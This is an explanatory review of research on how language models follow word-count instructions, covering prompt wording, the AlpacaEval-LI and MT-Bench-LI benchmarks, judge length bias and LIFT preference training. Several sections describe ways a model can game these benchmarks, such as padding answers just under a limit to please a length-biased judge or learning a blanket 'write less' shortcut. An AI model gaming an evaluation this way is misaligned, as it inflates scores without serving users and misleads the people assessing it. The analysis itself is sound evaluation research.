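Each of these benchmarks expresses length in one fixed way. Zhan and colleagues tested whether the wording matters, using 13 models that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They wrote 100 short factual or explanatory requests with exact targets of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words, worded the target in six ways, and collected three answers from each model for every combination. The table shows average results for 11 models because the main analysis leaves out the two Gemini models. The last column gives the average distance from the target.

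| Wording | Answers with exactly N words | Average error, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% | 2.96 |

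All six wordings mean the same thing, and the people who checked them broadly agreed on the meaning. Yet compared with the plain instruction, the worst wording cut compliance by about 20 percentage points and quadrupled the average error.

Negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the low scores, because the wording in the top row is negative and did as well as the plain instruction. In a follow-up with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for "Answer using exactly N words" but 36.7% for another positive sentence, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". That is not far above the 33.8% for the worst wording in the table. A longer positive sentence that kept the phrase "exactly N words" scored 48.2%. Zhan and colleagues conclude that several features of a sentence matter together, including its length and the position of the number.

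A simpler pattern also fits their results. Every wording that contained the phrase "exactly N words" came within 7 percentage points of the plain instruction, and every wording without it fell at least 8 points short. The wordings without it include four more "avoid" and "exclude" wordings from another of their tests, which scored 12 to 31 points lower than the plain instruction. The phrase may have been more common in the models' training data, though the experiment was not designed to test that explanation.

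Wording can also change which model looks best. With "Use no word count except N", Claude Sonnet 4.6 took first place from Claude Opus 4.8, which fell to fifth, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from seventh to third. Of the model pairs that were not tied, 24% swapped order. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a model's average and worst compliance over several wordings.

These results show that recent models still miss very short exact targets about half the time, even with a clear instruction. They don't measure how well the same models keep to a 300-word upper limit, which is far easier. Zhan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 with its reasoning turned off, so it could not draft an answer and count the words first. When they asked for a range of 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number, the "avoid" wording again did worst, but plain negation no longer made a clear difference.

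Some of the disagreement between benchmarks may also come from wording. *Ruler* uses "The response should have a word count of" followed by the number, which puts the number late in the sentence, as the weak positive wording does. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses "words or less" throughout and lists this single template among its limitations. A model trained on one template might follow it well but do worse when users phrase the limit differently.

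In deployed applications, a length instruction often competes with other instructions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models to write a short essay while following 10 to 160 rules, which always included a word range and an exact number of paragraphs. The share of answers that obeyed every rule fell as the number of rules grew. An answer failed if it broke any rule, so the decline does not show how often models broke the length rule.

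A prompt can also shorten answers without stating a number. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash edit how-to questions, such as "How to cook an omelette?", one idea at a time. An edit succeeded if the answer came out under 50 words. They told Gemini to make the answer adhere to a word count, but not what the count was. With GPT-5 answering, Gemini succeeded within four edits for about a third of the questions. When it was also given a list of strategies learned from earlier attempts, its success rate rose to 86%. With GPT-4o answering, the list raised the rate only from 30% to 49%.

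The successful strategies included explicitly limiting the answer's length, restricting its structure, and changing its tone. A developer who only wants brief answers could therefore get them without specifying a word count. But the experiment rewarded any answer under 50 words, so it measured brevity rather than compliance with a requested length. An edit that always produced ten-word answers would have succeeded every time, even for a user who wanted 45 words.

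## Comparing models under the same stated limit

A model can keep to every limit and still write useless answers. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* therefore combines compliance with a judgement of quality in two benchmarks, AlpacaEval-LI and MT-Bench-LI (LI for "length-instructed").

### How the two benchmarks work

AlpacaEval has 805 requests, from brainstorming to maths. Three of them already state a length, and the other 802 make up AlpacaEval-LI. For each request, the test runs as follows:

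1. Three strong models of early 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large) answer the original request, with no length stated.
2. The word count of the shortest answer becomes the limit. If that is 180 words, the tested model gets the same request under the line "Answer the following instruction using 180 words or less."
3. The shortest answer also becomes the baseline, which the tested model has to beat.
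4. A program counts the words in the tested model's answer. If there are too many, the answer loses automatically.
5. If the answer complies, GPT-4 acts as the AI judge and compares it with the baseline. It sees the original request but not the limit.

The length-instructed win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins. MT-Bench-LI applies the same procedure to the opening questions of the 80 conversations in MT-Bench, which cover eight areas such as writing, coding and reasoning. Each question appears with three sampled limits, some of which coincide, for a total of 240 prompts.

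This design guarantees that the baseline complies and that at least one strong model has answered each request within the limit. But the baseline is weaker than GPT-4 Turbo's inclusion suggests. With no limit stated, GPT-4 Turbo's answers were longer than the benchmark's limit on 91% of prompts, Claude 3 Opus's on 58% and Mistral Large's on 50%. A model's answer stays within the limit only if it is the shortest of the three, so GPT-4 Turbo supplied the baseline for only about 9% of prompts, Claude 3 Opus for 42% and Mistral Large for 50% (ties bring the total slightly above 100%). As evidence of the baseline's quality, Yuan and colleagues cite length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates of 50%, 40.5% and 32.7% for the three models. The unadjusted rates for Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large are 29.1% and 21.4%.

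### Splitting the win rate into compliance and quality

An answer must comply and then beat the baseline. If $V$ is the violation rate and $Q$ is the win rate among compliant answers, the length-instructed win rate is

$$W = (1-V)\,Q$$

The paper reports $V$ and $W$, and the last column of the table is calculated from them as $Q = W/(1-V)$. The results are for AlpacaEval-LI and date from 2024. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

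| Model | Average words, no limit stated | Average words, limit stated | Violation rate | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 282 | 180 | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 277 | 187 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 324 | 182 | 46.1% | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 219 | 183 | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 302 | 154 | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
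| Mistral Large | 223 | 158 | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 303 | 145 | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Llama-3-70B has the highest overall win rate, ahead of GPT-4o, because it kept to the limit nine times out of ten, while GPT-4o automatically lost 39% of its comparisons for exceeding it. Among compliant answers, GPT-4o's win rate is almost 16 percentage points higher. The overall win rate is the relevant measure for a developer whose application rejects long answers. One who can ask for a rewrite when an answer is too long is better served by looking at the compliance rate and the win rate among compliant answers separately.

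Llama-3-70B loses its lead on MT-Bench-LI. Its violation rate doubles to 20.3%, and its win rate of 28.5% is below GPT-4o's 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus comes first, with a win rate of 33.1% overall and 53.3% among its compliant answers.

The figures for compliant answers are hard to compare because each model complied on a different set of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit most often when the limit was over 200 words, so its compliant answers come disproportionately from prompts with shorter limits. If those prompts suit it, its 57.6% overstates its performance. The published totals are not enough for a direct comparison, which would need the verdicts for each prompt. For example, at least 51% of the prompts must have received compliant answers from both GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, but the totals leave open the possibility that Llama-3-70B won as many as three quarters of its comparisons on those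 prompts.

A model's violation rate depends partly on how long its answers usually are. With no limit stated, half of Mistral Large's answers were already short enough, compared with 23% of those from the April version of GPT-4 Turbo and only 16% of Llama-3-70B's. Llama-3-70B's low violation rate therefore reflects a response to the instruction, since its average answer length halved when the prompt stated a limit.

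### Tests of newer models

The EMNLP 2025 version of the paper lists the same outside models as the 2024 version. Later researchers have reused the prompts, but with a different test.

*Length Controlled Generation for Black-box LLMs* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses both benchmarks to test a program that makes a model revise its answers. The program counts the words in an answer, tells the model how many to cut, and asks for a new version. It then keeps or discards the new version based on its length and the model's own rating of its quality. With Llama 3.1 8B, close to 100% of answers met their length instruction after at most five rounds. A developer can therefore enforce a limit without changing the model, though this takes extra computation. AlpacaEval-LI measures only how well a model does in one attempt.

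Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, tested more recent models on the 175 prompts left in MT-Bench-LI after removing duplicates, but turned the limits into exact targets. Given a plain instruction, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the exact number of words 46.9% of the time and missed the target by 1.7% on average. The corresponding figures were 9.7% and 6.3% for GPT-4.1, 8.6% and 9.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and 4.6% and 14.3% for a compressed version of Qwen3-32B. These figures cannot be converted into violation rates for upper limits, which are easier to meet.

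Xie and Lee had o4-mini rate each answer on its own rather than against a baseline, and reported these ratings separately from compliance. This revealed a trade-off that a single win rate could have hidden. When they told GPT-4.1 to print a countdown number before every word, the share of answers with exactly the requested length rose from 9.7% to 74.9% according to their results table (their text also gives 96.3%), but the average rating fell from 4.84 to 4.06 on a ten-point scale.

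### One word over the limit

An answer that exceeds the limit automatically loses, so one extra word can decide the comparison. Under a 200-word limit, an excellent answer of 201 words loses to any baseline, while a mediocre answer of 200 words can still win. This rule suits a hard limit, but most readers would not notice the extra word.

The exact cutoff also depends on the word-counting code. Besides splitting contractions in two, the NLTK function converts each double quotation mark into a two-character symbol. The paper's punctuation filter doesn't recognise this symbol, so the code counts it as a word. By this count, *She said "yes"* has five words instead of three. The same code sets the limit, so the baseline always passes, but the tested model isn't given these rules. If the limit is 200 words and the model writes exactly 200 by an ordinary count, a single contraction puts the response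 over the limit and it loses.

A model that cannot control its length precisely does best to aim below the limit. Suppose it aims close to the limit, and 20% of its answers run over while the rest win 50% of the time. If answers that run over count as losses, its win rate is $0.8 \times 50\% = 40\%$. If it aims for shorter answers, and only 2% run over while the rest win 45% of the time, its win rate rises to $0.98 \times 45\% = 44.1\%$. The shorter answers score higher on the benchmark even where a user would have preferred the fuller ones.

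### Padding below the limit

Yuan and colleagues argue that a model cannot game their benchmarks by writing more, because a longer answer breaks the limit. This argument applies only to answers over the limit. AlpacaEval-LI offers a little more protection because its limit is the length of the baseline answer, so a compliant answer can never be longer than the baseline.

A judge that favours longer answers can still distort the results. The bias works against any compliant answer that is shorter than the baseline, and the disadvantage grows with the gap. If two models write equally good answers under a 200-word limit, one in 100 words and the other in 195, the judge will give the second model more wins. The best strategy with such a judge is to write as close to the limit as possible without exceeding it.

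Hiding the limit from the judge may make this worse. The limit is hidden so that the judge can concentrate on quality, since a program has already checked the length. But the judge then compares answers to a request that leaves length open, which is the ambiguity that stating the length was supposed to remove. It can fall back on its own length preference even though the user asked for something brief.

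The judge in these benchmarks was clearly sensitive to length. Both benchmarks use AlpacaEval's set-up with GPT-4 as judge, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* tested that set-up by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's unadjusted win rate against its own usual answers was 22.9% when it was concise and 64.3% when it was detailed. Some of that difference must be deserved, because the detailed answers also contained more information. The experiment doesn't show how much padding alone would have raised the win rate.

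None of the experiments on the two benchmarks tests for padding below the limit. A test could keep the limit fixed, such as at 200 words, and have the judge compare the baseline with three versions of the same answer: a 100-word original, a version padded to 195 words with filler, and a version extended to 195 words with useful material. A higher win rate for the padded version than for the original would show that the benchmark can be gamed. If only the useful material raised the win rate, the model would be using the extra words well. Soumik's test of AI judges uses expanded and truncated answers to make a similar distinction, but without stated limits.

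A newer judge might reduce the problem. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT-6 showed almost no average length bias on 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark that marks one answer in each pair as better. In the 1,135 pairs whose answers differed clearly in length, the longer answer was better 49.9% of the time, and GPT-6 chose the longer one 49.4% of the time. GPT-6 was also about equally accurate whether the worse answer was less than half as long as the better one (90.7%) or at least twice as long (91.7%).

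The evidence is different for medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one set of questions, and 1.66 to 3.00 places better on a set of medical conversations, depending on the number of turns. These figures compare answers to the same question under the same judge. They adjust for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position, but not for its completeness, so they cannot separate bias from a justified preference for more complete answers. The RewardBench result is stronger evidence about bias because one answer in each pair is marked as better. However, those pairs may also be easier to judge than two good answers that differ mainly in detail, and comparisons under a length limit will often involve two such answers.

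### How far the length-controlled win rate moves

The main alternative is to leave the prompt unchanged and use regression to adjust the win rate for length. Yuan and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with LIFT to follow length limits, then moved its adjusted score between about 23% and 29% by changing the stated limit. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 22.9% with no limit stated.

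A score meant to remove the effect of length should ideally not move this much. But when a model writes to a different length, the content of its answers also changes. In a related test, the researchers cut the limits to as little as a tenth of the original, which put nearly all of them below 50 words. If an answer that short leaves out something important, it deserves a lower score even from an unbiased judge. The six-point range therefore reflects both gaming and real differences in quality.

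*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* had already reported movements of this size. When models were prompted to be concise or detailed, the adjusted win rate of GPT-4 Turbo ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, and that of Claude 2.1 from 18.2% to 30.3%, while Mixtral 8x7B stayed between 23.0% and 23.7%. Across the models tested, the adjustment cut the relative variation between prompts from 25% to 10%, which made the score much harder to manipulate, though still not impossible.

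Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of lengths in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval requests within each of five word-count ranges and compared these answers with its usual ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested range | Average words | Unadjusted win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
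| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The adjustment works well over the first four ranges, where it reduces a spread of 50 points to about 10. Its result for the longest answers is odd, because the adjusted win rate falls by 18 points from the range below while the unadjusted one falls by only 4.

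*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a problem that may explain this. The regression can estimate how length affects a model's win rate only if that model gives both long and short answers. If nearly all its answers are several hundred words longer than the baseline's, the regression cannot reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of the model itself. AlpacaEval does not check whether the lengths vary enough. The paper suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers when they don't, so stating the length could also make the statistical correction more reliable.

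### Matching the length a model produced

Hu and colleagues propose a third approach, AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length without a regression or a stated limit for the tested model. Its references are GPT-4 Turbo's answers in the five word-count ranges. The tested model answers at any length, a program counts the words, and the judge compares the answer with the reference from the same range. For example, the judge compares a 320-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

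Comparing win rates on AlpacaEval with those on AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length, gives an estimate of how much of the benefit of DPO came from longer answers. On AlpacaEval, DPO raised the win rates of three Tülu 2 models (with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. On AdapAlpaca, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. By this estimate, most of the apparent improvement was real, and extra length accounted for about a sixth to a third of it.

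The researchers also compared the AI judge's preferences with people's. Twenty-five participants who worked in the technology industry or in research compared answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote under three prompts. Five people rated each part of the dataset. The table shows how often people and the AI judge preferred these answers to the reference.

| Prompt to GPT-4 Turbo | AlpacaEval: people | AlpacaEval: judge, unadjusted | AlpacaEval: judge, length-controlled | AdapAlpaca: people | AdapAlpaca: judge |
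|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

On AdapAlpaca, the judge's win rate is within about one point of the human win rate for all three prompts. Hu and colleagues contrast this with the length-controlled win rate, which is up to 24 points away from the human votes on AlpacaEval, and conclude that it has inherent problems. That comparison is unfair because the length-controlled win rate estimates what the verdict would be if both answers were equally long, whereas the people voted on answers of unequal length. Their votes on AdapAlpaca, where the lengths are similar, are a better benchmark for it. Measured against those votes, the gaps shrink from 24.4, 7.5 and 17.3 points to 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5, so the AdapAlpaca win rate is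 still closer to the human votes, but by a much smaller margin.

AdapAlpaca also leaves room for padding below a limit, because its length ranges are wide. A 40-word answer and a 190-word answer are both compared with a reference from the lowest range, where references average 146 words. The boundaries also create an incentive to stop early. A 199-word answer is compared with that short reference, but a 201-word answer is compared with one from the next range, where the average is 355 words. Narrower ranges would reduce this effect, but GPT-4 Turbo would have to write more references and keep to tighter lengths.

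The more important difference from AlpacaEval-LI lies in who chooses the length. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the tested answer, $|y|$ for its word count and $\succ$ for "beats". AdapAlpaca estimates

$$P\big(y \succ b_{|y|} \,\big|\, x\big)$$

where $b_{|y|}$ is a reference of roughly the length the model produced. With a stated limit $\ell$ and a baseline $b_\ell$ that meets it, AlpacaEval-LI estimates

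$$P\big(|y| \le \ell \ \text{ and } \ y \succ b_\ell \,\big|\, x, \ell\big)$$

AdapAlpaca compares each answer with a reference of similar length, so it never penalises a model for choosing a bad length. If a model answers a yes-or-no question in 900 words, its answer is compared with one that GPT-4 Turbo had to stretch to about that length. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a set length can harm its quality, so such a reference may be easier to beat than a natural answer.

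In an example from the AdapAlpaca paper, a model was asked whether a tweet was offensive, and its answer ran to more than 500 words. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 preferred this answer to a much shorter reference, but people preferred the reference. When AdapAlpaca replaced the reference with one of more than 500 words, GPT-4 and the people agreed, because the people no longer had the short answer they had preferred. A stated limit of 200 words would have made the long answer lose, but only because somebody had decided beforehand that 200 words was enough.

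## Adding length limits to preference pairs

Several of the strongest models of 2024 broke AlpacaEval-LI's length limits on more than a third of the prompts, possibly because they had few examples to learn from. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, by Yuan and colleagues, notes that public preference datasets contain few prompts that state a length. Its method, LIFT, avoids hiring raters again by making new pairs from ones that raters have already judged. It needs only the word count of each answer.

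### How LIFT builds the new pairs

LIFT turns ordinary preference pairs into training data in four steps:

1. Set aside every pair whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words.
2. From each remaining pair, make a new pair whose prompt states a limit 10 words above the length of the longer answer. Both answers meet this limit, so the original winner stays the winner.
3. Make another new pair with a limit drawn at random from the range between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer meets it, so the shorter answer wins, whichever one the raters preferred.
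4. Train the model with DPO on the original pairs and the new ones together.

Suppose raters preferred an answer of 250 words to one of 120. Step 2 gives a limit of 260 words, and step 3 gives a limit somewhere between 120 and 250, say 180. The model then trains on three versions of the comparison:

| Prompt | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 250 words | 120 words |
| "Answer the following instruction using 260 words or less", then the request | 250 words | 120 words |
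| "Answer the following instruction using 180 words or less", then the request | 120 words | 250 words |

A model cannot get all three right without reading the limit. Let $\Delta$ be the DPO score of the 250-word answer minus that of the 120-word answer. If the model ignores the limit, $\Delta$ is the same in every row, and the total loss is

$$-2\log\sigma(\Delta) - \log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

The minimum of this loss is 1.91, at $\sigma(\Delta) = 2/3$, only slightly below the 2.08 at the start of training. A model that reads the limit can make $\Delta$ positive in the first two rows and negative in the last, which brings the loss close to zero.

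The 120-word answer is an imperfect winner under a 180-word limit. Its writer had no limit in mind and left a third of the space unused. Across all the limits that step 3 could draw for this pair, the answer would fill about two thirds of the limit on average. The raters also preferred the 250-word answer. A condensed version of that answer might be a better example, but LIFT only relabels existing answers.

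### A miscount in the data

Yuan and colleagues applied LIFT to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a public dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They used the opening exchanges of English conversations, with the top-ranked answer as the winner and the next one as the loser. In 223 pairs, the answers differed by fewer than 10 words. They made two new pairs from each of the other 2,977, for a total of 5,954.

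The paper reports that the winner was longer in 1,894 of those 2,977 pairs and shorter in 1,083. It also reports that the limit reversed the winner in 1,083 of the new pairs. These statements cannot both be right, because the method reverses the winner once for every pair whose winner is longer, which would make 1,894 reversals. The EMNLP version has the same numbers.

The most likely explanation is that the number of reversals is wrong. In Cai and colleagues' similarly drawn sample of OpenAssistant, the chosen answer was longer in 59.8% of pairs. The corresponding figure in Yuan and colleagues' data is 59.2% (1,894 of 3,200). If the two labels were swapped instead, only about a third of the chosen answers would be longer.

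The count determines how strongly the new pairs favour short answers. With 1,894 longer winners, the shorter answer wins $1{,}894 + 2 \times 1{,}083 = 4{,}060$ of the 5,954 new pairs, or 68%. If the labels were swapped, it would win 82%. In the original data, the shorter answer wins only 36% of the pairs that differ clearly in length.

A model could therefore lower its loss with the crude rule of writing less whenever the prompt states a limit, regardless of the number. This rule picks the correct winner in 68% of the new pairs. It picks the wrong one only in the 1,894 new pairs where the longer answer wins under a limit that both answers meet.

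### Results on prompts with a limit

Yuan and colleagues trained four models from Meta. Two were base models, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B, which had learned to continue text but not to act as assistants. Meta had already trained the other two, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as assistants. The comparison models were trained with ordinary DPO on the 3,200 original pairs. All the DPO runs used $\beta = 0.1$.

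The table shows the results on AlpacaEval-LI, with the win rate among compliant answers calculated as before.

| Model | Training | Violation rate | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13.5% | 216 |
| Llama-2-70B-Base | R-DPO (α = 0.1) | 45.0% | 7.7% | 14.0% | 178 |
| Llama-2-70B-Base | LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 151 |
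| Llama-2-70B-Chat | DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 12.2% | 135 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | LIFT | 2.7% | 14.2% | 14.6% | 140 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 11.9% | 202 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 11.8% | 153 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 7.1% | 25.1% | 27.0% | 143 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIFT | 3.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% | 161 |

LIFT cut violations in all four models, and by far the most in the base models. For Llama-2-70B-Base, the violation rate fell from 65.8% to 7.1%, and the win rate rose from 4.6% to 13.6%. Almost all of that gain came from compliance, since the drop in violations alone would have raised the overall win rate to 12.5% if the win rate among compliant answers had stayed at 13.5%. The Llama 3 models' compliant answers won no more often with LIFT than with DPO. There is little sign that LIFT improved the answers beyond keeping them within the limit.

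The large gains also depend on starting with a model that follows length limits poorly. After ordinary DPO, Llama-2-70B-Base averaged 211 words when the prompt stated no limit and 216 when it did, so stating a limit did not shorten its responses. It had been trained on only a few thousand example conversations, few of them likely to mention length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already complied with the limit 93% of the time, and LIFT raised its win rate by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance on 802 prompts.

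On MT-Bench-LI, the violation rate fell from 60.8% to 10.0% for Llama-2-70B-Base and from 21.3% to 10.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate rose from 20.0% to 26.3%, a larger gain than on AlpacaEval-LI, though MT-Bench-LI has only 80 different questions.

Before DPO, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the winning answers to prompts with limits, but this was not enough to make them keep to the limits. Llama-2-70B-Base still exceeded the limit on 46.7% of AlpacaEval-LI prompts. Llama-2-70B-Chat exceeded it on 50.5%, up from 28.2% as Meta released it. DPO on the LIFT pairs then reduced these rates to 7.1% and 2.7%. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning on winning answers never shows a model an answer that loses because it is too long.

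### Why a length penalty doesn't do the same job

R-DPO, the length-regularised version of DPO from Park and colleagues, treats the 250-word and 120-word answers quite differently. In ordinary DPO, the strength with which a pair changes the model is proportional to $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is now the winner's score minus the loser's. R-DPO changes this to

$$\sigma\big(-\Delta - \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

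At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so the ordinary strength is 0.5. If each word counts as one token and $\alpha = 0.1$, a winner 130 words longer than the loser reduces the strength to $\sigma(-13)$, about 0.000002, and the pair has practically no effect. If the shorter, 120-word answer is the winner, the strength is close to 1. R-DPO at this setting therefore learns mostly from pairs with a shorter winner.

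R-DPO's length penalty makes a model's answers shorter in general but doesn't train it to follow a stated limit. Llama-2-70B-Base trained with R-DPO averaged 187 words on AlpacaEval prompts without a limit and 178 on prompts with one. Its violation rate was 45.0% when the prompt stated the limit, and 48.6% of its answers would have exceeded the same limit when the prompt didn't. With a weaker penalty, $\alpha = 0.01$, the violation rate was 63.8%.

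Yuan and colleagues say they had to reverse the sign of the length term in Park and colleagues' formula. This is puzzling, because the formula given above already penalises length, and reversing the sign would reward it. But their R-DPO models wrote shorter answers than the DPO model, so the code evidently applied a penalty.

### Following the number or just writing less

Given the 68% imbalance, LIFT may achieve its low violation rates mainly by making responses shorter in general. A model that answered every prompt with a length limit in 20 words would almost never break AlpacaEval-LI's limits, which average 180 words according to Cai and colleagues.

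The LIFT models averaged 140 to 161 words, most of the space available, so they did not comply simply by keeping every answer short. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, replacing DPO with LIFT raised the average from 143 to 161 words while cutting violations by more than half. Since its answers grew longer on average, the model must have shortened the ones that would otherwise have exceeded their limits.

The test that cut limits to as little as a tenth of their original length provides better evidence. Most limits in the training data were between 50 and 300 words, and nearly all the tightest test limits were shorter than these. The DPO version of Llama-2-70B-Base exceeded almost all of the tightest limits, and the R-DPO version behaved similarly. The LIFT version exceeded fewer than 10% of the limits, however tight they were. On MT-Bench-LI it exceeded fewer than 20%, while the other two exceeded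 80% once the limits were cut to less than 0.6 of their original length.

The LIFT version's answers must have become much shorter as the limits tightened, because they averaged 151 words at the full limits and answers of that length would have failed the tightest test. The handwriting example shows the same pattern, with answers of 12, 31 and 70 words under limits of 20, 40 and 80.

However, the tighter test measured only compliance. So did a test on the GSM8K maths problems, with limits ranging from 0.9 down to 0.1 of the reference solution's length. The LIFT version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct never exceeded a limit. But the shortest limits leave little room for working, and the paper does not report how many problems the model solved.

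Cai and colleagues got a much worse result with LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds pairs with minimum lengths ("or more"). They used it to train four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average length of the models' answers to AlpacaEval-LI prompts with "or less", and to the same prompts with "or more" instead.

| Model trained with LIFT-plus | "Or less" | "Or more" |
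|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 107 words | 550 words |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 24 words | 303 words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 7 words | 664 words |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 35 words | 413 words |

These models seem to have learned to shorten their answers when given a limit, largely regardless of what the limit was. Nearly all the short answers met the limit, but almost none beat an answer from the model before preference training. Cai and colleagues call this a "short bias".

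LIFT-plus differs from LIFT, and the other models and training settings could also have contributed. But its "or less" pairs follow LIFT's rule, so the crude shortcut is a real risk with this kind of data. Yuan and colleagues may have avoided it partly because of how they chose which copy of each model to keep. They saved a copy every 200 steps and compared the copies' win rates on 253 validation prompts, with and without limits, and a copy that wrote seven-word answers would have done badly. Anyone who trains with LIFT and tracks only the violation rate would miss the problem.

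Testing a generous limit would also be useful. If a model normally answers a request in 200 words, a limit of 1,000 should make no difference. An answer shorter than usual would show that the presence of a limit had an effect. LIFT's training data do not cover this case, because the loosest limit is always only 10 words above the length of the longer answer.

### What happens when no limit is stated

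If training on stated lengths removed length bias in general, the effect should also appear on prompts that state no limit, such as the standard AlpacaEval prompts. The next table compares DPO with LIFT on those prompts. Its third column shows how many answers would have exceeded the limit in AlpacaEval-LI.

| Model | Average words, DPO → LIFT | Longer than the unstated limit | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
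|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | 211 → 220 | 60.7% → 65.7% | 8.6% → 9.9% | 13.1% → 15.4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 218 → 242 | 66.8% → 75.9% | 12.6% → 12.9% | 23.3% → 20.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 188 → 158 | 45.1% → 33.9% | 7.8% → 7.2% | 13.9% → 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 308 → 285 | 86.5% → 85.1% | 25.8% → 22.7% | 26.3% → 26.5% |

Default length rises in some cases and falls in others, with an average drop of 5 words here and an average rise of about 9 on MT-Bench. The paper gives one result per model and method, so some of these shifts may be due to chance differences between training runs.

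The third column shows this more clearly. The LIFT version of Llama-2-70B-Chat exceeded the length limit on 75.9% of prompts when the limit was not stated and on 2.7% when it was. The model had learned to shorten its answers on request rather than to be brief in general.

Whether LIFT shortened or lengthened default responses also depends on the baseline. Llama-2-70B-Chat averaged 296 words as Meta released it, 218 after DPO and 242 after LIFT. Both methods used the OpenAssistant pairs, so the drop from 296 words is not evidence for adding limits.

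Average length is only an indirect measure of length bias. A more direct test is to check whether a longer version of the same answer still scores higher when the prompt states no length. Cai and colleagues ran this test on reward models trained on LIFT-plus data. They rewrote the winning answers at three lengths, keeping the meaning the same, and found that scores still rose with length. This is evidence that adding length limits to preference pairs does not eliminate length bias, although it comes from LIFT-plus and from separate reward models.

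The claim that LIFT fixes length bias therefore has little support. The experiments show that a model can learn to follow a length limit while its default length stays roughly the same. That is enough for a developer who always states a limit, but it doesn't help a user who states none and gets 300 words where 100 would do.

R-DPO shortened the default answers of Llama-2-70B-Base from 211 to 187 words on AlpacaEval and from 189 to 163 on MT-Bench. But the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.45 to 6.53 out of 10, while LIFT scored 7.54.

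Yuan and colleagues say that LIFT causes no loss of performance on ordinary prompts. This is roughly true, but for Llama-2-70B-Chat their text quotes the unadjusted win rate, which rose slightly, rather than the length-controlled one, which fell by 2.8 points. For the Llama 3 models, the EMNLP version quotes only the length-controlled win rates, which rose, while the unadjusted ones fell. Only Llama-2-70B-Base improved on both measures.

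On the maths, coding and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, all four models also scored lower with LIFT than with DPO, by between 0.03 and 0.53 points. (The published table has two columns swapped for Llama-3-8B-Base, as its overall scores confirm.) There are only 30 such questions, so the drops could be due to chance, but they are worth checking in a larger test.

### One template, upper limits and words

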